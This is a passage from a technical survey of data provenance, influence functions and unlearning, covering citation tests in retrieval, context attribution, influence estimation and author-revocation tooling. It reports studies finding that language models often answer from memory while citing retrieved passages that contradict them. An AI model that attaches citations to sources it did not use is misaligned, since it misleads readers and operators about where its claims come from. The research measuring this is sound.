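*Cited but Unused* tests whether retrieved documents cause a model's answer by altering the documents. The researchers gave a model a question and five retrieved passages, then picked out a value, usually a date, that appeared in both its answer and the passages. They replaced that value with a false one throughout the passages, including the titles, and asked again. A model that reports the false value has relied on the passages, while one that repeats the original has relied on its memory. The researchers discarded cases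 in which the question itself contained the value, and most cases in which the answer contained both values or neither.

For example, when the passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, one model still gave the correct year, 1977, but cited three of the altered passages. The same model accepted a passage that dated the first iPhone to 1967.

The main test used 800 questions per model. In the table, B stands for billions of weights:

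| Model | Claims answered from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage-based claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 | 98% |

The two smallest models seldom cited anything. The other four attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same rate as for claims they took from the passages. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing about where a claim came from by seeing that it has a citation.

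Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, although the differences between the three largest are uncertain. Llama relied on memory more often than a Qwen model nearly twice its size, so size isn't the only factor. The tests did not include models above 14 billion weights, and today's leading systems could rely on memory more or less often than the models tested.

The design is sensitive to details. An earlier version altered the passages but not their titles, so a model could read "2016" in the heading "2016 Summer Olympics" and appear to remember it. Correcting this reduced the rate for the 7B model from 18.7% to 8.2%. The size of the change to the date also matters:

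| Distance from the true date | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years (the main test) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model has good reason not to move a modern event back by 150 years. The experiment therefore measures resistance to contradiction as well as reliance on memory, and the smallest change gives the fairest estimate. Adding four worked examples of the citation format to the prompt raised the 7B model's rate from 5.4% to 12.6%.

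### Corrections that don't reach the answer

These results bear on revocation. Suppose Dana Reyes leaves Harlow Foods, and the operator updates all three documents with her new employer. An assistant that learned the old fact in training may still name Harlow Foods and cite one of the updated documents as its source. In the experiment, as in this example, no passage contained the old value, but the models still gave it in up to 15.7% of the claims tested.

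That figure understates how often the old value appeared. In another 140 cases, the 14B model reported the altered value but also stated the original and objected that the source looked wrong. *Cited but Unused* counts these answers as based on the passages, which is reasonable for a study of citations, but they are also failures for someone who wants the old value gone. Together with the 56 memory claims, they bring the number of answers containing the original value to 196 of the 420 that the researchers could classify, or 47%. The model objected less often when the false date was closer to the truth, doing so in 43 cases when the date was changed by two to five years.

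Entailment checkers, programs that judge whether a passage supports a statement, may not help operators catch these answers. Four such checkers did little better than chance at telling claims made from memory apart from passage-based ones. Even a checker that read only the cited passage scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing.

*Cited but Unused* attributes this to the structure of the problem, since a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That argument is sound for ordinary use, because if the documents are unaltered and the remembered fact is correct, the cited passage supports the claim and even a perfect checker would approve it. But it doesn't explain the result of the experiment, where the cited passages contradicted the claims and the checkers failed because they overlooked a changed date.

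Searching the cited passage for the value in the answer would have been a much simpler check, and it would have worked. For the 7B model, the cited passages contained the claimed value for none of the 35 memory claims, but for 96.5% of the cited claims that came from the passages. After correcting or deleting a document, an operator could therefore run this search and flag any answer whose value is missing. This would work for dates, numbers and names, but not for conclusions that the model expresses in its own words.

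### Measuring influence by removing sentences

Altering a fact requires knowing which fact to alter, but context attribution works on any statement. It measures how the probability the model assigns to the statement changes when parts of the input are removed. The simplest version, leave-one-out, removes each sentence in turn, which takes one run of the model per sentence. It misses sentences that support the same statement, since removing one leaves the others in place. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation by using a smaller model to discard unpromising sources, with some loss of accuracy.

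ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced, removes many sentences at once. It draws a random selection of sentences, keeps those, and calculates the probability p that the model would produce its original statement from them. After repeating this a few dozen times, it fits the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d.

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if not, and wᵢ is that sentence's score. The logarithm converts a probability, which lies between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value. The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes most scores to zero, which is appropriate because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate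 effects.

Effects don't simply add up when documents repeat each other. Suppose any one of the three documents about Reyes is enough for the assistant to name Harlow Foods, and its confidence, measured by the left-hand side of the formula, falls by D only when all three are missing. Leave-one-out gives each document a score of zero. Without the LASSO adjustment, ContextCite's formula gives each document D/4, because a document matters only in the quarter of cases where the other two are absent. These scores correctly show that all three are relevant, but they wrongly predict that deleting the newsletter alone would weaken the answer. The polynomial n + p + a, with one provenance token per document, correctly predicts the effect of every deletion.

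*Cited but Unused* compared ten attribution methods on the same claims, to see which could tell memory claims from passage-based ones:

| What the method measures | Number of methods | Average score across six models |
|---|---|---|
| How far the passages change the model's prediction at the disputed value | 2 | 0.79 |
| The same change, measured over a whole sentence or answer | 2 | 0.67–0.70 |
| The effect of removing passages or keeping only some of them | 4 | 0.59–0.67 |
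| Whether a passage supports the claim | 1 | 0.51 |
| How strongly the model's probabilities favour the evidence over memory | 1 | 0.46 |

The researchers also ran ContextCite on the 7B model, with 64 runs per claim, and it scored 0.51. ContextCite's task is to predict the effect of removing text, and this score doesn't mean that it fails at that. If a model can produce a date without the passages, and two passages also contain it, removing one passage changes little, whichever source the model used.

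Even the best methods in the table mostly detect what the model already knew. The 7B model could state the value without any passages for 220 claims, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of them. On such claims, the leading method's score fell to 0.65. No model's scores justified warning readers, because more than half of the warnings would have been false. At present, altering a document and asking again is far more reliable than inferring the source from a single answer's probabilities. An operator who controls the documents can run this test on any model.

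### Algebraic provenance for retrieval

The retrieval step can have exact provenance if the store contains structured facts. *PAGR* (Wang and Wu, 2026) proposes a design that gives each fact a provenance token and derives further facts by fixed rules. If the store contains "Reyes works for Harlow Foods" (token r) and "Harlow Foods is in Leeds" (token h), a rule can derive "Reyes works in Leeds" with the label r · h. Learned components, such as a search model, may suggest where to look, but the system certifies a fact only if it comes from an approved source or has a derivation that a program can check.

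Wang and Wu prove that replacing any learned component, including the language model, can't let an uncertified fact into the certified set, because every fact has to pass the same check and no learned component has a part in that check. They also prove that a search misses a certified fact only if it started in the wrong place, stopped after too few steps or wasn't allowed to follow the necessary kind of link. An operator can test each explanation by relaxing one limit at a time.

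Deletion works as it does in a database, by setting tokens to zero. But PAGR attaches tokens to facts, which makes revoking documents awkward. All three documents about Reyes state the same fact, so an operator who withdraws the newsletter has to decide separately whether the other two keep the fact in the store. Labelling the fact n + p + a would settle this automatically.

All of this depends on the facts being right when they enter the store. A language model would probably extract them from text, and it could misread a sentence. Wang and Wu therefore require an independent check that the source states the fact, and recommend publishing that check's error rate. They describe the work as entirely theoretical, so there is no evidence yet of how well such a system would perform or how much it would cost to maintain.

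The guarantee also does not cover the language model's answers, because PAGR gives the model certified facts with their sources and derivations but does not control what it writes. If the operator retracts every record of Reyes's employer, the theorems ensure that no certified fact names Harlow Foods, but the assistant can still name the company from its weights. Wang and Wu leave the faithfulness of its answers to a separate test.

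## Retraining tests of influence functions

An operator can test the effect of a retrieved document by removing it and asking the question again. Testing a training example the same way means retraining the model without it, which no company could do for each of a billion examples. Influence functions estimate the result of that retraining from the finished model. The method comes from 1970s statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to deep learning. In 2026 several groups checked its estimates by retraining mostly small models.

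### From one example's weight to the loss on a query

The loss is a measure of a model's error on an example. Let L(θ, z) be the loss of a model with weights θ on example z, and let θ* be the weights with the lowest average loss over n training examples. The query q is the output someone wants to explain, such as the sentence "Dana Reyes works for Harlow Foods". Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive the formula in three steps:

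1. **Reweight one example.** Give example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises (1/n) Σ L(θ, zᵢ) + ε L(θ, z). With ε = 0 this is ordinary training, and with ε = −1/n the example is gone.
2. **Find how the best weights shift.** At the minimum, the slopes of the total loss are all zero. Reweighting z disturbs this balance by ε∇L(θ*, z), where ∇L is the gradient, and the weights must move until the slopes are zero again. How far they move depends on the Hessian H, a table of how fast each slope changes as each weight changes. The shift per unit of ε is −H⁻¹∇L(θ*, z).
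3. **Find how the loss on the query shifts.** Multiply the query's gradient by the shift in the weights. For removal, ε = −1/n, so

change in L(q) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(θ*, q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z).

A positive result means removing z would raise the loss on q, so z supported that output. Koh and Liang's original version has the opposite sign because it gives the effect of adding weight to z.

Suppose the model is a single number that should be as close as possible to the training examples 1, 2 and 6, and the loss is half the squared distance. The best number is the average, 3, and the curvature of the loss is 1. The slope of the loss for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing it will move the best number by (1/3) × (−3) = −1, to 2. The true answer is the average of 1 and 2, which is 1.5. The formula is wrong because it assumes the best number changes in a straight line as the example's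 weight is reduced to zero, when the actual path is curved. The error shrinks as the dataset grows, and with 1,000 examples the formula would predict 99.9% of the true shift.

### Assumptions that large models break

The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from that point. Neither assumption holds for large neural networks. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains, these networks have many equally good sets of weights, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. In some directions the loss is flat or curves downwards. If it is flat in any direction, H has no inverse, just as zero has no reciprocal, and the formula is undefined. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the formula performs poorly in practice in its original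 form.

The usual fix replaces H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, a version of the curvature that is never negative, and λ is a small positive number that makes the curvature positive in flat directions. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used this fix on language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the repaired formula estimates what would happen if a developer took the finished model and trained it to do worse on one example, while penalising any change to its weights or its other predictions. This is different from retraining without the example. The altered model keeps nearly everything it has learned, whereas a retrained model starts from nothing and may learn the same thing from other examples. Someone checking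 whether a deletion meets the retraining standard needs to know what retraining would produce.

Removing one example often changes a large model less than changing the random order of the data does, so even a perfect estimate of retraining might find little effect. Sindlinger and colleagues also note this weakness.

### Approximating the curvature

The larger models in that study have 356 million weights, so the full Hessian would have more than 100 quadrillion entries and be too large to store, let alone invert. The researchers compared three substitutes for it.

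Gradient similarity, or GradSim, omits the curvature. It scores a training example by how closely its gradient aligns with the query's. The score is positive if a training step on the example would also lower the loss on the query.

TrackStar estimates the curvature from the gradients. It averages the products of pairs of gradient entries over the training data and over the queries, then uses the result to give less weight to directions that nearly all the queries share. Otherwise, features common to every query, such as a standard phrasing, could dominate the scores.

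K-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix one layer at a time. Within a layer, each example's gradient is the product of two lists, the numbers entering the layer and the error signal coming back to it. K-FAC treats the two as statistically independent, so it can replace one large table with two much smaller ones. For a layer of 1,024 by 4,096 weights, this reduces storage from about 18 trillion numbers to 18 million.

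All three also used random projection to compress each gradient to 4,096 numbers per weight matrix, and scaled it to length 1. Scaling stops examples with unusually large gradients from dominating the ranking, but it has a side effect on short sentences that affects the results for facts.

### Following the training run

Another family of methods drops the assumption that training has finished at a minimum and follows the steps that training took. Suppose a developer leaves example z out of step s of a run with T steps. Write η for the step size and θₛ for the weights at step s. The change in the query's loss is approximately

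ηₛ ∇L(θ_T, q)ᵀ [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁)] ∇L(θₛ, z).

The last factor is the update from z that is missing when z is left out of training. Each bracket carries the effect of that omission through one later step, which accounts for the resulting changes to later updates. Subtracting only a record's own update would miss these changes.

MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) takes this approach further. It gives every training example a weight of 1 and treats the whole training run as one function from those weights to the query's loss. It then calculates the function's slope with respect to each weight, which researchers call the metagradient. This calculation works backwards through the run and needs the model as it stood at each step, but storing every version would take far too much space. According to *GUILD* (2026), a paper on data collection for robots, the software saves only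 some versions and recreates the others by rerunning training from the nearest earlier one.

According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), computing a metagradient takes about as much compute as training the model. A metagradient gives a slope for each training example, and adding up the slopes for any set of examples predicts how removing that set would affect one query. Ilyas and Engstrom, who introduced this method as MAGIC, found these predictions nearly perfect. But each new query needs its own metagradient, so Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC out of their comparison.

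MAGIC also has a narrower target than the retraining standard, because it predicts what one specific run would have produced with the same random choices but different data. Averaging over several runs gives a prediction for a freshly trained model, but takes several times as much compute.

Other methods that follow the run use cheaper approximations, and some describe the wrong run. Many assume plain gradient descent, while developers usually train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version for AdamW and compared both with the results of leaving an example out of one step and completing the run. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders:

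| Model | Step size | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network (digits) | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network (digits) | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Matching the optimiser helped in every case, but the step size mattered just as much. Most of the remaining error came from replacing each curved step with a straight line. That error grows with the step size and with the amount of training after the example, so the scores are least reliable for data used early in training. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate each score's error without retraining. The estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true errors, so users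 could at least tell which scores to distrust.

Their test leaves an example out of a single training step, but a deletion request covers every step that used the record, and errors could add up across those steps.

### Training with and without a property

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the data that taught a model something. They divided a training set into sentences with and without a certain property, then trained one model on the full set and another only on the sentences without the property. If only the first model passed a test item, they took the removed sentences to be responsible and counted how many of them were among the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores for that item.

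The models followed the design of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Their training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, which here are words or pieces of words, not provenance tokens. For grammar, each test item was a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and a model passed if it gave the correct one a higher probability. The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, using a sample of 5 million sentences. These are the results for the largest training set, where guessing would give an accuracy of 50%:

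| Correct and incorrect sentence | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, filtered data | Top ten with the property: GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98% | 91% | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86% | 54% | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 59% | 45% | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75% | 50% | 12% | 20% | 30% |

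K-FAC was the best of the three on every grammar rule. Its results were far better than random selection would give, but for the last rule seven of its ten sentences lacked the property. For facts, no method exceeded 35% on the 5.6-billion-token sample of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, or 26% on Wikipedia. TrackStar was slightly ahead of K-FAC there.

The researchers also ran BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks sentences by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It scored 100% on "himself" and "herself", which is unsurprising because the researchers had defined that property by the presence of such words. It matched the best influence method on "Which girls ran?" and did worse on the other two rules and on facts.

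The comparison on facts is unfair to BM25, a keyword search method. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" cancels "Paris", so BM25 searches only for "France". BM25 did substantially better when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone. They also cite two earlier studies in which BM25 beat influence methods at finding sentences that state a fact.

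*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) reports the opposite for a model with a billion weights. The top 50 results from gradient similarity included 49% of the training sentences that expressed a queried fact, against 35% for BM25. But gradient similarity took 15 minutes to score 5,473 sentences against 66 queries, so a keyword search is still a sensible first step for finding documents that state a fact.

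### Facts that survived filtering

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the retrained models on a benchmark of 7,731 facts, such as the capital of Poland. They kept only the facts whose two names (here, Poland and Warsaw) appeared together in at least ten training sentences, which left 601 facts for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia. They counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the right answer first for all three wordings of the question.

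For each fact that the full model had learned, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names. They also removed sentences with only one of the names, unless that name appeared in 30,000 sentences or more. In total this took out 0.6% of the Common Corpus sentences and 1.2% of Wikipedia's. Accuracy after retraining fell by only 3 to 4 points, from 18.8% to 15.1% on Common Corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia:

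| Which model had learned the fact | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Full model only | 52 | 261 |
| Both models | 61 | 398 |
| Filtered model only | 30 | 158 |
| Neither | 458 | 2,404 |
| Total | 601 | 3,221 |

The full model knew 52 of 601 facts and 261 of 3,221 that the filtered model did not. These shares are small partly because neither model knew most of the facts. Of the facts the full model knew, filtering removed 46% on Common Corpus and 40% on Wikipedia. That is a larger effect than 3 or 4 points suggests, but the filtered model still knew more than half of these facts after the removal of nearly every sentence that seemed to support them.

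Some sentences probably escaped the filter. "Its capital is Warsaw" doesn't name Poland, so it would stay if Warsaw were a common enough name. A model can also answer correctly without having been trained on the fact, for instance by giving the city that appears most often in its training data or by drawing on related facts. The 30 and 158 facts that only the filtered models got right show how indirect such effects can be. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing sentences about Warsaw made the models less likely to give it as the answer to questions about other capitals, so that they could correctly answer Prague for the Czech Republic.

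Some of the movement must also be due to chance, because they trained each model once and shuffled the data differently for each. So 52 and 261 are not exact counts of the facts that depended on the removed sentences.

On a smaller Common Corpus sample of 1.3 billion tokens, filtering removed 40 of the 73 facts the full model knew, and accuracy fell by 9 points. Larger collections may contain more ways to arrive at the same fact, although this comparison also involved different model sizes and sets of facts.

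The low precision for facts looks worse because the researchers calculated it only for facts that the filtering had removed. These were the cases in which the sentences they were looking for were most likely to matter.

### Indirect evidence

Many of the other sentences in the top ten were related to the test sentence in some way. For "the boy hurt himself", K-FAC retrieved sentences like "the boy hurt his knee". For "anymore", it retrieved some sentences with only a negation and others with only a word of the same type. Depending on the rule, 79% to 99% of the sentences that did have the property contained the same key word as the test sentence, so the method was partly matching words.

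For facts, 66% of the top ten results from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the fact's two names, and 19% mentioned both. A few had the right relation but the wrong name, such as "capital of" with another country. More than a fifth were fragments without a verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the scaling of gradients to equal length, which makes a single name count for more when the sentence contains little else.

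The method may have retrieved a sentence that mentions only Paris by mistake, or training on that sentence may have made the model favour Paris as an answer. Finding out which requires retraining without the retrieved sentences, which this study didn't do. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this test for grammar. They scored 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences for their influence on 15 grammatical rules, set aside those that directly showed the rule, and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest. They then retrained from the same starting weights with the data in the same order.

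Removing the 60,000 most influential sentences for a rule lowered accuracy on that rule more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. This held for all 15 rules and all five starting points, with a median extra drop of about 12 points and a range of 3 to 44. Removing the same number of sentences chosen by keyword search lowered accuracy less. Removing the influential sentences for one rule lowered accuracy on that rule by a median of 11.4 points and on another rule by 0.3. Direct examples made up at most 34% of the influential sentences for any rule, and usually much less.

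This is good evidence that influence functions can find data that matters even when it doesn't look relevant. But it comes only from models with 67 million weights, and the largest drops mostly involved rules the models had barely learned. It also tests only whether a large group of high-scoring sentences has an effect, not whether the scores predict the size of that effect.

Results are less consistent for fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied how often four language models declined to answer unanswerable questions. They deleted or doubled the weight of the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the most positive or most negative influence scores for this behaviour, then retrained the models. The effects were weak, sometimes went in the opposite direction to the prediction,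 and were not reliably larger than for random examples. Rewriting the answers in the same examples shifted the behaviour as intended, and by more than rewriting random ones. The scores were therefore useful for choosing examples to edit, but failed to predict the effect of reweighting, which is what the formula estimates.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, had more success with deletion. They fine-tuned models on datasets in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice, then retrained without the examples that scored highest for "evil" behaviour. The behaviour fell substantially in every dataset. Their best method replaced the loss on one query with the activity of a direction inside the model that represents the trait. This is possible because the influence formula works for any quantity with a gradient. Telling harmful advice from ordinary advice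 is probably easier than finding the few examples that affect a behaviour in a normal dataset, which may explain why their result differs from Luo and colleagues'.

### Disagreement between methods

Two methods that measure the same influence should rank training examples in much the same order. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models and five fine-tuning tasks, using 1,000 documents for each combination. Some methods used gradients, and others used the model's internal activity, a separate text-comparison model or shared words. Rankings from gradients had almost no correlation with rankings from text-comparison models. Even gradient methods agreed only weakly on the full order when one of them included curvature.

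Schoenegger and Roth argue that such methods may still be interchangeable for some purposes, because one method's scores could often predict which of two documents another would rank higher. Their test is too easy to pass when the purpose is deciding what to delete. For each query, it fits a new rule with a single adjustable number, which can be negative, so two methods would get a perfect score even if they ranked documents in exactly opposite orders, the worst possible disagreement for deletion.

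The researchers warn that a person could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about a dataset. In a dispute over payment for training data, for example, each side might find a respectable method that supports its case. The comparison didn't include retraining, and it doesn't show which method is right.

### Why single-example scores need not add up

Deletion requests often cover many records, and the easiest way to predict their joint effect is to add their scores. Adding a second 6 to the earlier example of 1, 2 and 6 raises the average to 3.75. Deleting one 6 then lowers the average by 0.75, but deleting both lowers it by 2.25, three times as much. When only one is deleted, the remaining copy makes up for much of the loss.

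The error is reversed when someone adds data. Starting from 1 and 2, adding a 6 raises the average by 1.5, and adding a second 6 raises it by only 0.75. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes this error for near-duplicate training examples, where adding up scores counts the overlap twice. It proposes an extra term for each pair of examples, based on their joint effect on the query. This term has a similar purpose to the joint term in the two-record regression.

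The standard test of additivity is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, retrain a model on each, and add up the influence scores of the examples in each subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and how the retrained models behaved. A high score means that the sums are useful for ranking subsets, but a low one may mean either that the individual influence scores are wrong or that the effects don't add up.

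*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which every individual score is correct but the summed scores don't predict the results of retraining. Four groups of training data, a, b, c and d, produce an ability only if the training set includes a or b and also includes c or d. By symmetry, each group's Shapley value, its fair share of the credit, is 1/4. The pairs {a, c} and {a, b} both total 1/2, but the first produces the ability and the second doesn't. If every subset in the test has two groups, all the totals are equal, so their correlation with the retraining results is undefined.

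The provenance polynomial (a + b)(c + d) gives the right answer for all 16 subsets. Leave-one-out scores would do even worse than Shapley values, because all four would be zero.

The same paper fits models that allow for such interactions. On a task with 12 groups of training data, one model's direct predictions for each subset had a correlation of 0.16 with the retraining results, compared with 0.03 for the sums of its individual scores. Allowing for interactions helped, but a correlation of 0.16 is still poor, and the test used only two random seeds.

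### Comparison with provenance

Influence functions can estimate the effect of training examples on any differentiable model, including deep networks whose provenance polynomials nobody could write out. The estimate also has a sign, so it can identify examples that made an output less likely. The polynomials for positive queries cannot represent such negative effects.

Influence functions don't produce witnesses. If the three documents about Reyes were in the training data, the operator couldn't learn from a list of scores that any one of them is enough for the model to name Harlow Foods, or that all three would have to be removed to prevent this.

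Influence estimates also have no accuracy guarantee for large networks. PrIU's error in regression has a proven bound, but there is no comparable bound on the difference between an influence estimate for a language model and the result of retraining it. Deng and colleagues' error estimate helps rank scores by reliability, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum error.

MAGIC uses the chain rule to combine the slopes of successive training steps, much as a database combines the labels of successive queries. But the slopes are accurate only for small changes to the full dataset, while a provenance polynomial stays exact after the operator sets any number of tokens to zero. Deleting a thousand records may be far too large a change for the slopes to be accurate, and an operator would have to retrain the model to find out.

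## Unlearning tests that start from traced records

Influence scores estimate how a training record affected a model, but people who ask for deletion seldom name training records. Dana Reyes might ask a developer to remove the staff newsletter from a model, or to stop the model from naming her employer. Unlearning software can't act on either request until someone turns it into a forget set, the list of training records to remove.

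Most unlearning research skips the tracing step. The best-known benchmarks, TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, all date from 2024 and come with the target already chosen. The target is a group of invented authors in TOFU, a set of news articles or books in MUSE, and hazardous technical knowledge in WMDP. Later work has examined how to choose the forget set (the data to be unlearned) and whether a model still has the knowledge after that set is removed.

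### From a request to a forget set

A developer can infer the forget set from the model's behaviour. In *The forget-set identification problem*, D'Angelo, Gullo and Stilo (2025) start from "unwanted" examples, on which the model's predictions should change, and "wanted" examples, on which they should stay the same. They look for training records whose removal, followed by retraining, changes every unwanted prediction and as few wanted ones as possible. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, like the problem of choosing which database records to delete so that an answer disappears from a query's results. To avoid retraining for every candidate set, they estimate each record's impact on each example and choose records whose combined impact is large on the unwanted examples and small on the wanted ones.

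The test used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten categories. For 1,000 unwanted images from one category, the method selected an average of 19,266 training images to remove. Retraining without them changed the prediction for 99.9% of the unwanted images and preserved it for 96.5% of the wanted ones. But a whole category contains only 6,000 images, less than a third of the number removed.

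The forget set is so large because the prediction has to change, which the retraining standard doesn't require. D'Angelo and colleagues' goal is closer to removing a fact than to removing a record's effect.

The person making the request can also get the list wrong. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, trained a model on facts about invented authors, then unlearned some of them by gradient ascent, which is training in reverse to make the chosen text less likely. One request covered five facts that the model had learned about each of 20 authors. Another added five facts per author that it had never seen. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer:

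| Facts | Before unlearning | Request for learned facts only | Request that adds unseen facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and in the request | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but left out of the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

After the first request, the omitted facts about the 20 authors had become only slightly less likely than facts about unrelated authors, so making the model forget some facts about a person did little to remove the others. Adding facts the model had never seen to the request barely improved the forgetting and did considerable damage elsewhere. In a database, by contrast, deleting a record that isn't there changes nothing.

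Kim and colleagues propose prompting the model repeatedly about a person and building the forget set from the claims that appear consistently in its answers. They distinguish this from provenance because the method doesn't identify which document the model learned a fact from.

Records of where training data came from and estimates of what influenced a model suit different requests. If Reyes wants the newsletter's effect gone, the developer needs to find every training line made from the newsletter, including lines that make no visible difference. The developer can list those lines from a record kept during data preparation, without access to the model. If she wants the model to stop naming her employer, that list is too short, because the conference programme and the newspaper article state the same fact. The developer might find those sources by estimating influence from the model's behaviour,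 but the search would be only as reliable as the estimates.

### How OriginBlame records origin

Xue (2026), in *OriginBlame*, presents software that keeps such a record. It doesn't discover who wrote something. It takes authorship from a source that already has it, such as Wikipedia's edit history, and preserves it while developers turn the source into training data. The software stores four kinds of entry:

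1. **Authors.** Each has an identifier, a name, an email address and a mark that shows whether the author has withdrawn.
2. **Source sections.** Each entry gives the source file, its licence and year, and its authors.
3. **Training lines.** Each has a hash, or fingerprint, of its exact contents and a list of the sections it came from.
4. **Token ranges.** Before training, developers convert text to tokens (here pieces of words) and pack many documents into one long file. OriginBlame stores each document's token count and source sections. Adding up the counts of all earlier documents gives the position where a document begins.

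To revoke an author, the operator changes the mark on that author's entry, which is the only change needed for training lines at that point. When someone next asks which lines are revoked, the software finds every section with that author and then every line made from those sections. The operator can delete those lines from the data files. Token ranges have to stay in place because deleting one would shift all later positions. For these, the software produces a list of ones and zeros marking the ranges for an unlearning program to target.

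As a provenance polynomial, a section is the product of its authors, so setting any one author to zero removes the section and every line made from it, however little that author contributed. OriginBlame also tracks only the direct link from source to final line, and developers can't add it to a dataset once the original links are lost.

### Over-deletion, overhead and broken links

Xue tested revocation on 10,000 records made from Chinese Wikipedia pages:

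| Contributor | Records traced | Whole dataset as a multiple of traced records |
|---|---|---|
| InternetArchiveBot | 7,953 | 1.3 |
| Walter Grassroot | 1,712 | 5.8 |
| KLBot2 | 499 | 20 |
| HuangQQ | 99 | 101 |

The figure of 101 only compares OriginBlame with discarding the entire dataset. Each record came from exactly one page, so, as Xue acknowledges, a developer who kept one file per page with a list of contributors could have deleted the same records. A test on Linux source code is more informative because it had authorship data for individual lines. Among 1,000 heavily edited files, deleting every file with a contribution from Linus Torvalds would have removed nine times as many lines as necessary.

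The Wikipedia figures also show how much data could be lost if every contributor had a veto. Withdrawing the contributions of InternetArchiveBot, a program that repairs dead links, would remove four-fifths of the records, nearly all of which consist of other people's writing.

Tracking adds modest overhead in most cases. On Wikipedia data, it slowed processing by 1.3% to 4.0% with one widely used data tool and by 2.1% to 19.0% with another, and it increased storage by about a quarter to a third. On Linux code, it slowed the second tool by up to 41% because the files were small and quick to process. Revoking an author took about 0.02 seconds with 220,000 records.

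Any edit to a training line changes its hash and breaks the link to its source. OriginBlame repairs these links by looking first for exact matches and then for lines with similar meaning, which it finds by comparing a language model's numerical representations of the text. In a test, Xue altered 10% of lines, deleted 5% and added new lines equal to another 5%. OriginBlame then found a source for 96.3% of the lines in a set of about 1,000 and 98.2% in a set of about 100,000.

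These rates count every line for which the software found a source, even if it was the wrong one. In the larger test, the second search matched 13,222 lines, but the test had edited only about 10,000, so at least 3,000 of the matches must have been lines inserted as new. Those lines were altered copies of old ones, so giving them the old source is defensible. But the edits were random character substitutions, so the test is little evidence of whether the software can trace text that someone has summarised or rewritten.

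### How NPO and RMU work

Xue tested whether traced records make better forget sets using two 2024 unlearning methods, negative preference optimization (NPO) and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU).

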